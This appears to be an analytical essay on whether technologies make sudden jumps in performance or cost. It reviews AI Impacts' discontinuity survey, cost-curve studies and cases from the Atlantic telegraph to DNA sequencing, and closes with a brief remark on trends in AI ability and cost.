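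Grace reports that 63 events produced jumps of at least ten years of progress in the 37 trends (38 by the count on the project's main page). Fifteen of the jumps were robust, ten of them of more than a century and five of between 10 and 100 years. The other 48 were not remarkable because the earlier trends were so unclear, although many of these jumps were also of more than a century. The table lists the ten large, robust ones.

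| Event | Year | Measure that jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | 1858 | size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
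| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of passengers and military loads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy per kilogram of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 500 |
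| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

None of these measures is a cost, and neither are the measures behind the five smaller robust jumps, which came from the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, an airspeed record, pellets shot into space and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Four of the ten large jumps are in speed across the same ocean, so the list is less varied than its length suggests.

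AI Impacts also counted jumps separately for features, such as the size of a ship, and for measures of performance, such as the cotton a worker can gin in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Share with any jump | Share with a jump of over 100 years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 81% | 69% | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 50% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 33% | 0% | 0.3 |
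| All others | 8 | 13% | 13% | 0.6 |

The features jumped far more often than the performance measures. This fits the idea that progress is smoother on measures closer to what buyers care about, but there were only six performance trends. Features may also jump more because a record for size or height belongs to one object, and a single rich enthusiast can set it. Trends in object size averaged more than five jumps each.

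Only three measures in the survey were what AI Impacts calls value proxies, which take account of cost. None of them jumped, but this is weak evidence that such measures jump less often than others. Across the whole survey, 53% of trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. If measures of cost jumped just as often, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the three did (0.47 cubed). For large, robust jumps, which 32% of trends had, the chance would be about a third.

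The cost data were also poor. The real price of books fell sharply after printing arrived in Europe, but it seems to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Grace thinks the data are too uncertain to conclude much. AI Impacts doubts that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 caused a large jump in the cost of ginning, but says it may have caused a moderate one. For the full cost of treating syphilis, including side effects, the researchers found no ready figures and formed a rough impression. For explosives, they had the few prices used in the atomic bomb comparison. In a footnote, Grace says that measures of value were particularly hard to trace, so the survey was more likely to miss jumps in them.

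### How much rests on judgement

An earlier version of the survey included 68 jumps of over ten years, 37 of them over a century, in 17 trends. The current version includes 88, 39 of them over a century, in 20 trends. Grace expects many details to change with more work, but she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

Grace's post gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, but according to AI Impacts a balloon had reached more than four miles in 1803. The mistake doesn't affect the 227-year figure, which was calculated from a much higher previous record of about 17 kilometres, from 1914. A more serious problem is that the size of a jump can depend on which trend is used. The Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structure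 of the day. AI Impacts counts it as a moderate jump based on the smaller figure, which comes from a trend with only four points.

The *Great Eastern* is the clearest case of a jump that depends on the assumed trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship to carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) gives its tonnage (an old measure of carrying capacity) as 22,990, about six times that of the largest warship. No long record of ship sizes in general exists, so the paper uses the Royal Navy's biggest ships as a stand-in. This is reasonable, because the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest.

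The record tonnage for a navy ship rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or 0.43% a year. At that rate, the sixfold increase to the *Great Eastern* would have taken 419 years. The ship came three years after the last record, so it was 416 years early. But navy ships had grown faster in the later decades. If the trend starts in 1804, when the record was 2,530 tons, growth was 0.8% a year and the *Great Eastern* was about 210 years early. If it starts in 1839, the ship was about 130 years early.

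A different curve changes the answer much more. Naval tonnage happens to follow a hyperbola quite closely:

**tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)**

where c and d are constants. On this curve 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, at which point the predicted tonnage is infinite. No ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of a trend that allows ships of any size by 1869. The *Great Eastern* was so large that the hyperbola doesn't reach its tonnage until less than a month before that date, so it scores almost the full 11 years. Using weight in place of tonnage gives 13.

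| Past trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| Exponential from 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential from 1804 | about 210 |
| Exponential from 1839 | about 130 |
| Time until another ship was longer | 41 |
| Hyperbola, infinite in 1869 | 11 |

*Discontinuous Progress*, an independent investigation by Nuño Sempere, gives the figure of 41 years and describes Brunel as skipping ahead just as shipbuilders were changing from wood to metal. This is probably the best figure, since it is based on what shipbuilders went on to do. Both extrapolations failed. The hyperbola predicted ships of unlimited size by 1869, and the exponential from 1637 implied that nobody would match the *Great Eastern* until about 2270. One liner exceeded its length in 1899, and another exceeded its gross tonnage in 1901. But the 41-year figure could only be calculated afterwards, so this method can't show at the time whether a technology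 has jumped.

The ship was a commercial disaster. There was never enough traffic to the Far East to use it there, so its owners put it on the Atlantic, where it couldn't compete with faster ships. Its first American voyage took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, and interest alone came to $5,000 a day. According to Grace, nobody ever filled its holds, and its owners sold it in 1864 after years of losses. The record for ship size jumped because someone could raise the money to build a ship six times too big for its market.

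The Paris Gun was similar. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city, so Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. These two cases show how a feature can jump when a buyer stops caring about the cost, without any sudden change in what engineers can do.

### A less selected sample

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so its 32% is at best an upper bound on how often a trend contains a large, robust one. To get a fairer figure, Sempere reviewed 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Guessing that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he put the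 chance that a technology ever has a large, robust discontinuity at roughly 10% (4 out of 50 is 8%, which he rounded up).

A commenter on the essay explained that AI Impacts' figure came from a series of steps. Researchers collected data only after somebody had suspected a jump and a researcher had found it promising after a quick look. The 32% is the share of those cases that passed the final test. Eight of Sempere's technologies also appeared in AI Impacts' survey, and he had marked seven of them as plausibly big. AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

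Sempere's sample is broader, but he mostly relied on Wikipedia entries and his own judgement, and he warns that a person interested in discontinuities will tend to see them. He also didn't fix a measure when he asked whether each technology had jumped. His 12 big cases include nuclear weapons, but his method can't distinguish a bomb that jumped in energy per kilogram from one that jumped in cost. The only large collections of data for that purpose are the ones economists and physicists have assembled on prices.

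### Cost curves

These researchers mostly use two simple models of how costs fall. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines both. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, it falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

**Moore's law: cost after t years = C₀ × e^(−rt)**

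**Wright's law: cost after x units = C₁ × x^(−w)**

If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fifth. Both laws can hold if total production grows exponentially at a rate g, because x^(−w) then becomes e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with r equal to w × g. Their predictions differ when production suddenly speeds up, as it does in a war. Under Wright's law, costs then fall faster per year, but each doubling of total production still cuts them by the same fraction.

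Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to various past dates and checked its predictions against the later data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5% for each additional year of forecast. Starting from no error, predictions would be off by less than a factor of two after twenty years.

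Wright's law has an unfair advantage in such tests. As *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out, its forecasts use production figures from later years, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, the errors of the two models are highly correlated.

Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) is the most useful study for judging sudden falls in cost. They modeled the logarithm of cost in 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by a steady trend and a random shock, so the effect of a shock is permanent. Successive shocks can be correlated.

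The size of forecast errors follows from this. Let K be the typical size of one year's shock, and suppose we estimate the trend from m past changes and forecast τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the τ future ones add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated trend is itself off by about K ÷ √m a year, which over τ years adds K²τ² ÷ m. So

**typical forecast error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)**

Farmer and Lafond found that when they scaled the errors by their own version of this formula, the errors for many technologies and forecasting distances followed the same distribution. Data full of sudden collapses in cost would probably not have fit a single distribution so well.

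The 2017 study gives the average yearly change and the typical shock for individual products. The last two columns below, calculated from those figures, show how far cost would have to fall in one year, beyond the usual trend, to count as a ten-year discontinuity, and how many typical shocks that equals.

| Product | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical yearly shock (K) | Extra fall needed for a ten-year jump | In typical shocks |
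|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 7.3% | 4.7% | 53% | 16 |
| Milk | 2.0% | 2.3% | 18% | 9 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 3.8% | 2.4% | 32% | 16 |
| Neoprene rubber | 2.1% | 2.0% | 19% | 11 |
| Phthalic anhydride (used in plastics) | 7.3% | 15.2% | 53% | 5 |

Typical yearly shocks run from 2% to 15%. They are about as large as the yearly trend or somewhat smaller, except for phthalic anhydride, whose cost was very erratic. A ten-year jump would take a shock 5 to 16 times the typical size. If shocks followed a bell curve, even one five times the typical size would occur less than once in three million years. Large shocks are probably more common than that, and the 18 prices behind the phthalic anhydride figures are too few to estimate how much more common. But a tenfold fall in one year would take a shock 15 times the typical size for the most erratic product in the table, and about 100 times for milk.

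Many small steps can still take costs far from where people expected. With 20 past changes, the formula gives a typical error of about 20% for a ten-year forecast of the cost of cars. The trend would halve that cost over the same decade. For phthalic anhydride, the typical error after ten years is a factor of 1.8.

### Poor first versions

The cost curves describe products that already have a market. The best general account of the earlier stage is *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) by Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts survey. He looked at inventions that gave people important new abilities and left out things like ship size, which he thinks often reflects somebody's wish to build a big ship. He concluded that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast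 sailing ship, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser made a spot too faint to photograph for publication.

His explanation is that it is easiest to get a device working by concentrating on one or two qualities and neglecting the rest. Building a practical version first means solving more problems at once, without the lessons from a bad version. Progress is then often very fast, because the first version leaves so many easy improvements undone. For example, the greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser arrived in 1960, that intensity doubled every six months for over 15 years.

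Korzekwa calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows. He attributes this to the rush, the secrecy and the extreme scarcity of fissile material, which made the designers solve the practical problems before they tested anything. He is right about performance, but on cost the bomb fits his pattern fairly well. By every estimate based on money already spent in 1945, it was 4 to 73 times as expensive as TNT for the same energy, and its cost per ton then improved by about 66% a year. If it started at four times the price of TNT, it would have matched TNT's cost in under three years at that rate.

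In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader rejected Korzekwa's explanation in favour of the critical-mass argument. Korzekwa replied that an easier first device would have been larger and heavier, but not necessarily weaker. A gun-type plutonium bomb, for example, would have been too long for an aircraft. He also pointed to the laser, whose physical advantage over older lights was at least as big as the bomb's over TNT. The first laser was still nearly useless, because trying again was cheap. The Hiroshima bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium, so its designers had a strong reason to get it right the first time. The comparison suggests that a huge physical advantage isn't enough to make a first version powerful.

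Korzekwa says he made no statistical check, and he puts the chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. A commenter objected that he drew his examples from a list of suspected discontinuities, which leaves out technologies that arrived gradually, such as computers and mobile phones. Korzekwa basically agreed, because his sample depends on each technology having a clear first version. However, some of his cases, including penicillin, turned out not to be discontinuities by AI Impacts' definition.

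### Picking the measure afterwards

Commenters on both Korzekwa's and Sempere's essays raised a more basic objection. They argued that a determined researcher can find some measure and some period on which any invention's progress looks smooth, so finding smooth progress is worthless. The reader who disputed the bomb's design gave explosive power per dollar as an example of such a measure. He wrote that people in 1930 could have learned how important nuclear weapons would be only from the physics, not by extrapolating from the records of conventional explosives.

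The complaint would be fair if people had tried twenty measures and kept the smooth one. But cost per unit of explosive power is the obvious thing for a buyer to ask about, and theories of gradual progress make a prediction about it that could have been wrong. AI Impacts also paid people to find jumps, which makes a smooth result on any one measure harder to dismiss. The critic is right that the physics was the better guide to the bomb's power, but it would not have predicted the price well.

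Another commenter proposed asking whether a change was abrupt for the people it affected. A few specialists may watch a measure rise for years without knowing that it matters, and then everyone else is surprised. On this view, shipbuilding could improve smoothly in Europe and still shock Tokugawa Japan. The question is sensible, but it concerns warning and secrecy, and neither the AI Impacts survey nor the cost studies collected data that would answer it.

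### Prices that begin on the first day of sale

The cost studies can't detect a jump in cost where one would occur, at a product's introduction. A price series starts when the product first goes on sale, and each yearly change compares the product's price with its own price a year earlier. The first price has no earlier price in the series, so it can't register as a fall, however low it is.

Suppose a service costs $100 a unit with an old product, and that price falls 2% a year. A new product then provides the service at $10 a unit, and its price falls 8% a year. Each product's price falls smoothly, so a study that tracked the two separately would find no jump. But the price of the service fell 90% when the new product arrived, which is about 115 years of progress at the old rate. To detect that jump, a researcher has to follow the service across both products, as AI Impacts tried to do with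 explosives.

If the new product arrives at $500 instead, there is no jump. Its price takes about 25 years to match the old product's, and from then on the cheapest price of the service falls by 8% a year instead of 2%. If first versions are poor, as Korzekwa describes, we would expect this kind of bend in the price curve. Bends were common in the AI Impacts survey, but they usually came with jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. Almost all of those trends measured features or performance. Nobody has assembled enough long price series for services that span changes of product to say whether cost usually bends or jumps when a new technology takes over.

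## Paired comparisons: inventions that jumped on one measure, checked on cost

For a few inventions, we have enough records to compare their prices with those of the methods they replaced. Four of the ten large jumps in the AI Impacts survey were in speed across the Atlantic, and companies published the prices of telegrams and tickets. Some government spending on missiles is also public. Superconductors, nuclear electricity and DNA sequencing add cases from outside transport. Sequencing differs from the others because its cost itself fell abruptly.

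### The Atlantic telegraph

Messages between New York and London used to go by ship, and even the fastest steamers needed more than a week. In the summer of 1858 a cable carried a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria to President Buchanan in about 16 hours. Grace points out that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. At six words an hour, 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as a crossing. The cable failed after six weeks, and ships were again the fastest method for the next eight years.

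AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump in 1858 at 2,085 years of progress, and finds another of 1,335 years in 1866, when a permanent cable opened. Both figures are for a 140-character message. AI Impacts chose that length somewhat arbitrarily, which matters for the 1858 cable but hardly at all for the 1866 one. Hopkins and Bond's *Miscellaneous Information Pertaining To Submarine Telegraph*, a table from an old reference book, gives the 1866 cable's early speed as eight words a minute. At that speed, a ten-day steamer would deliver a message sooner only if it were longer than 115,000 words, the length of a long book.

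Telegraphy can also be measured by multiplying the capacity of each line by its length. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no discontinuity of ten years or more on this measure between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts warns that the study contains uncorrected errors but expects the conclusion to hold. A rough calculation shows why the cables don't stand out. An operator sending 40 words a minute along Samuel Morse's first line, 40 miles from Washington to Baltimore, would have moved 1,600 word-miles a minute. The 1858 cable carried about 200 and the 1866 cable about 17,000. Telegraph lines had been getting longer for twenty years, but they couldn't compete with ships until one crossed the ocean.

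The cable was far more expensive than the mail. Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"* reprints the magazine's complaint from August 1866. The published price for its 20-word message was £20, but the company charged £24, or $120 in gold, because it also counted the date. A letter of up to half an ounce cost 24 cents, according to GFF Postal History's *That Doesn't Seem Fair* (2023), and the *Postal Convention with Great Britain* allotted 16 cents of that to the sea crossing. The shortest telegram, at about $100, cost some 400 times as much as a letter. If the letter held 400 words, the cable cost more than 8,000 times as much per word.

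*Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population*, Müller's history of the cable business, traces how the tariff between Britain and New York fell.

| Date | Tariff | Shillings per word |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1866 | £20 for up to 20 words | 20 |
| End of 1866 | £10 for up to 10 words | 20 |
| 1867 | £5 for 10 words | 10 |
| 1869 | £2 for up to 10 words | 4 |
| 1872 | 4 shillings a word | 4 |
| 1888 | 1 shilling a word | 1 |

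The price per word fell fivefold in three years and twentyfold in 22. Even so, 20 words in 1888 cost about $5, or 20 times the letter rate of 1866. The tariff stayed at a shilling a word until after the First World War. Müller estimates that only about 3% of the world's population could afford to send a telegram around the globe.

These prices overstate what it cost to send a message. Müller describes how the cable companies formed a pool to share the Atlantic traffic and keep out competitors. PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used* reports that in 1867 the cable was earning $2,500 a day while running at 5% of its capacity. When the company halved its rate, daily revenue rose to $2,800, so traffic must have more than doubled. The extra messages cost the company almost nothing, because nearly all its spending had been on the cable itself. A full cable could have earned the original $2,500 a day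 at a twentieth of the price, or about $5 a message.

Merchants and newspapers paid because they needed the news quickly. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) studied the cotton trade for a year before and after the cable opened in July 1866. Mail steamers had taken 7 to 15 days to bring Liverpool's cotton prices to New York, and the cable brought them in one. Exporters could then ship more when demand was high, and the price gap between the two cities shrank. She estimates the gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from selling more.

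Customers also found ways around the tariff. One news telegram could serve a whole cotton exchange, whose newsroom passed it on to merchants for free. Firms also used code books to shorten their messages. In one fireworks maker's code, the word "festival" ordered a case of three mammoth torpedoes. The cost of learning a useful fact therefore fell faster than the price per word, but sending a long letter by post was still cheaper than telegraphing it.

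### Flying the Atlantic

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919, in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts estimates that this jump in crossing speed equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aeroplanes had become fast gradually. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, the record average speed for a liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross the ocean. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic in one hop takes a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes had been getting faster by about 9% a year for 16 years by the time they had that range, and all of that progress entered the Atlantic crossing record at once. In the separate record for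 airspeed, AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more until 1956.

The size of such a jump depends on how long the threshold keeps the new technology out. Let ship speed grow at a rate a and plane speed at a rate b. For every year that planes can't cross,

**the eventual jump grows by (b − a) ÷ a years of progress**

because the gap between planes and ships widens by b − a while ships move forward by a. Liners went from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or 1.3% a year. With planes improving at 8.8%, each year of waiting added about 5.5 years to the jump. Sixteen years of waiting added 89, and with the Flyer's original six the total is 95. This is much smaller than 351 because it assumes an exponential trend in ship speed. A straight line rising by about 0.22 knots a year would give AI Impacts' figure. On either trend planes were far ahead of ships, but whether the lead was one century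 or three depends on the choice of curve.

When Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919, nobody could buy a ticket for such a flight. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Beginnings of Commercial Transatlantic Services* dates the first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane to 28 June 1939, although airships had carried passengers in the meantime. Pan American charged $375 one way. Time's *Cheaper by Air* gives the pre-war first-class fare on a Cunard liner as about $287, so flying cost about 30% more than sailing first class, and ships also had cheaper berths. After the war Cunard raised its minimum first-class fare to about $360, while the air fare was still $375 and likely to fall to $325. By then, 27 years after Alcock and Brown's flight, the air fare was close to the first-class sea fare, partly because the sea fare had risen.

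Fares then fell quickly. Time's *Aviation* reports the first tourist fare between New York and London as $270 one way and $486 return, compared with $711 return in first class. Later in the 1950s, Time reported a new return fare of $391.50. Consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1939, so after inflation each crossing on that return ticket cost about a quarter of what Pan American's first customers had paid per crossing.

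Fares are also an unreliable guide to cost. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *The Shape of Things to Come*, Pan American's president, Juan Trippe, wanted to charge $256 just after the war, but the other airlines in what was basically a cartel insisted on $375. If Trippe could have made money at $256, a seat cost the airline at least 30% less than the fare.

A jump in speed doesn't always make a service cheaper. Concorde crossed the Atlantic at 1,035 knots in 1973, which AI Impacts counts as 19 years of progress. But The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* describes supersonic travel as too expensive and fuel-intensive to be commercially viable, and the airlines retired Concorde in 2003. Crossing times have barely changed since the jets of the 1960s.

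### Missiles that had to be fast

A plane can have a long range and still be slow, but a ballistic missile can't. Its engine burns for only the first part of the flight, and after that it coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels

**range = v² ÷ g**

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To go 1,600 miles it needs a speed of about 5 kilometres a second. About 3.6 of that is horizontal, which is roughly 7,000 knots.

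The Soviet R-7 made the first successful intercontinental flight in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, which puts it about 500 years ahead of the trend. The previous entry on the paper's list is a 1945 airliner at 288 knots. The R-7's speed is uncertain, but it would have had to be under 2,314 knots for the jump to be less than a century, and a missile that slow would have come down within 300 kilometres, roughly the range of the German V-2 rocket of 1944.

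Grace concludes that missiles had to produce a large jump if they crossed the ocean when they did. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a rocket had to fly far faster than any plane to get across. She adds that someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump. Physicists could likewise have calculated the atomic bomb's jump before anyone had built one.

A December 1960 study by the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group compared missiles with bombers on cost. Chapla (1961), in *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31*, sent the White House a summary. The study ranked weapons by the number of targets they would destroy per dollar, counting yearly running costs and a share of the original investment. The Minuteman missile, in a fixed silo, ranked best for striking first, but the planned B-70 bomber looked competitive against known fixed targets if each plane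 could hit many of them. For retaliation, the study found that once the country had a good basic force, it didn't much matter which system it bought more of.

The analysts assumed that every American missile would get through Soviet defences, and they warned that early cost estimates for new weapons are almost always much too low. Both points suggest that the study made missiles look more cost-effective than they were. Even so, it found no cost advantage close to the advantage that missiles had in speed.

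Unit prices show a similar pattern. Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* puts a B-52H bomber at $42.9 million in 1996 dollars and each of its bombs at about $4.9 million. A Minuteman III missile cost about $48.5 million with its warheads.

| Weapon | Warheads or bombs carried | Cost with weapons | Cost per warhead or bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 3 | $48.5 million | $16 million |
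| B-52H, lightly loaded | 4 | $62.5 million | $16 million |
| B-52H, fully loaded | 20 | $141 million | $7 million |

Per weapon, a bomber with four bombs cost about the same as the missile, and a fully loaded one cost less than half as much. If defenders shot down half of the fully loaded bombers, the cost per delivered bomb would double to $14 million, still slightly below the missile's. These figures leave out crews, maintenance and silos, and bombers are expensive to keep flying, so the full costs were probably closer to even or favored the missile.

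Missiles also had large development costs. Encyclopedia Astronautica lists the first Minuteman model at $1.32 million per missile, after about $2.1 billion of development. Spread over the 800 built, development adds $2.6 million per missile, which makes the average cost about three times the marginal cost. For the first nine atomic bombs, the average was nine times the marginal cost. The United States built many more missiles than it had built bombs by 1946.

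### Superconducting wire and nuclear electricity

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts. In 1986 a ceramic called LaBaCuO₄ was 26 years ahead of that trend, and in 1987 YBa₂Cu₃O₇ was another 140 years ahead, or about 57 kelvin at the old rate. Grace notes that physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but YBa₂Cu₃O₇ worked at over 90. After that the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

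The jump mattered to engineers because it passed 77 kelvin, the temperature at which liquid nitrogen boils. That made it possible to cool a superconductor with this cheap liquid, while the older materials needed expensive liquid helium. But YBa₂Cu₃O₇ is a brittle ceramic and was difficult to make into long wires. It took about twenty years for companies to sell tape made from it in quantity.

Engineers price such wire in dollars per metre for each thousand amperes it can carry. The tape cost several hundred dollars around 2010 and perhaps a hundred a decade later, against some tens of dollars for copper. Niobium-titanium, the alloy in most hospital scanners, costs about a dollar but needs helium cooling. These prices are rough, because a wire's capacity depends on its temperature and the surrounding magnetic field. The higher record temperature saved money on cooling long before it produced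 a cheap wire.

Nuclear power stations, like the atomic bomb, get their energy from fission, and their fuel brought a similar leap in energy per kilogram. A kilogram of natural uranium in an ordinary reactor gives about 20,000 times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, and its electricity cost roughly ten times as much per kilowatt-hour as electricity from the coal stations of the day.

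Better fuel could never have made electricity thousands of times cheaper, because most of a power station is not fuel. Apart from the reactor, a nuclear station has the same kind of turbines, generators and cooling equipment as a coal station. If fuel accounts for a share s of the cost of coal power, then free fuel would cut the cost by a factor of at most

**1 ÷ (1 − s)**

and only if the rest of the station cost no more than before. If s is one half, the cost halves. In fact a nuclear station costs more to build, since it needs heavy shielding and safety systems, and this can easily cancel the saving on fuel.

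In 1963, only six years after Shippingport, an American utility ordered a nuclear station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, because it expected the electricity to be cheaper than coal power. The price made progress look faster than it was, because the manufacturer, General Electric, had offered a fixed price and lost money on contracts of this kind. American stations ordered later cost several times as much to build, even after adjusting for inflation. Nuclear power was thus roughly competitive for a while and then became less so, and its cost improved slowly, with some reversals.

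### DNA sequencing, where the cost fell first

The National Human Genome Research Institute, an American government agency, has published cost data from 2001 onward for the sequencing centres it funds. Reading a million bases, the letters of DNA, cost $5,292 in September 2001 and $397 in October 2007, which is a fall at a continuous rate of about 43% a year. A year later it cost $3.81, about a hundredth as much.

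Sequencing had already been getting cheaper so quickly that the hundredfold fall equals only about 11 years of progress at the earlier rate (ln(104) ÷ 0.426). Subtracting the year that passed leaves ten, which is just enough for AI Impacts to call a discontinuity substantial.

The new machines also read shorter stretches of DNA. The older method read 500 bases or more at a time, while most of the new machines read fewer than 150. They made up for this by reading millions of fragments at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so researchers had to read each part of the genome more often. The institute assumed six readings of every position with the old method and thirty with the new one.

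| | October 2007 | October 2008 | Fall | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million bases | $397 | $3.81 | 104-fold | 10 |
| A human genome | $7.1 million | $340,000 | 21-fold | 6 |

The cost of a whole genome therefore fell only a fifth as far as the cost of a base, and on that measure the jump fails the ten-year test. The date of the fall also depends partly on when the institute's own centres switched to the new machines, which they did at the start of 2008, although companies had been selling them since about 2005. A series that followed the cheapest sequencing anyone could buy might show a more gradual fall.

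### The cases side by side

The table lists the atomic bomb with the other inventions. The cost column compares each invention with the method it replaced, either at the time of the jump or when the invention first went on sale.

| Invention | Measure that jumped | Years ahead of trend | Cost against the older method | How cost then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | about 400 times a letter | fell fivefold in 3 years, but never matched the mail |
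| Atlantic flight, 1919 | crossing speed | 351 | no service until 1939, then 1.3 times a first-class berth | level with first class around 1946 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military load | about 500 | roughly level with bombers by the early 1960s | no clear series |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | no usable wire at first, later many times copper | still falling decades later |
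| Nuclear electricity, 1957 | energy per kilogram of fuel | not calculated | about 10 times coal | close to coal in the 1960s, then worse |
| DNA sequencing, 2008 | cost per base | 10 | about a hundredth | kept falling |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | energy per kilogram | about 7,000 | 4 to 73 times TNT for the same energy | cheaper than ordinary bombing of cities by 1948–49 |

The jumps in the first three rows come from a threshold that the choice of measure partly creates. All three rows measure speed across the Atlantic, so gradual progress over shorter distances doesn't count until the technology can cross. If we measure the capacity of telegraph lines times their length, or the speed of aircraft anywhere, the jumps mostly disappear. Rocket speeds had also been rising before 1957. The atomic bomb is different because energy per kilogram doesn't depend on crossing a distance. No existing weapon,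 for any purpose, was making gradual progress between 2 and 4,500 times the energy per kilogram of TNT.

Cost lagged where builders had to pay for something large before they could sell anything. An Atlantic cable cost millions of dollars however few messages it carried, and the Manhattan Project's factories were a similar fixed cost. The early customers were governments, cotton merchants and newspapers, who would pay a lot for speed or power. As output grew, the fixed cost was spread over more units, and prices fell further where competitors appeared, as on the Atlantic cable route in 1869. The telegraph became five times cheaper in three years. Passenger flights took twenty years to begin, because nobody could sell seats on a plane that needed all its lifting power to carry fuel.

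DNA sequencing, by contrast, did fall abruptly in cost, because laboratories were already buying it in bulk, the new machines did the same job, and their designers were trying to make it cheaper. The machines produced shorter reads, but buyers could partly make up for this by sequencing more. Cost can apparently jump when an invention does an existing job for existing customers in a new way, without needing a new industry first. That is a reasonable guess from one case, and the fall was only just large enough to count as a jump.

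We can't estimate from these comparisons how often cost jumps, because most of the inventions were included after somebody noticed a leap in speed, temperature or energy, and sequencing was included because its cost fell. An invention that cut the price of cement tenfold without breaking any technical record might have been missed. Three of the cases also involve the same ocean, and two rely on cartel prices. The cases do show that an invention can make several centuries' worth of progress on one measure without saving any money. Finding out how common that is would require a list of inventions compiled without looking at how they turned out.

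## Measurements of AI systems: ability and cost per task

In December 2024 an AI system from OpenAI set a record on a set of puzzles that earlier systems had mostly failed, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. The atomic bomb of 1945 was similar in that it was far more powerful than other bombs of the time but cost more per unit of explosive energy. The puzzles are unusual, though, because on broader measures AI's ability has risen steadily, faster since 2024 but without a sudden jump, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly.

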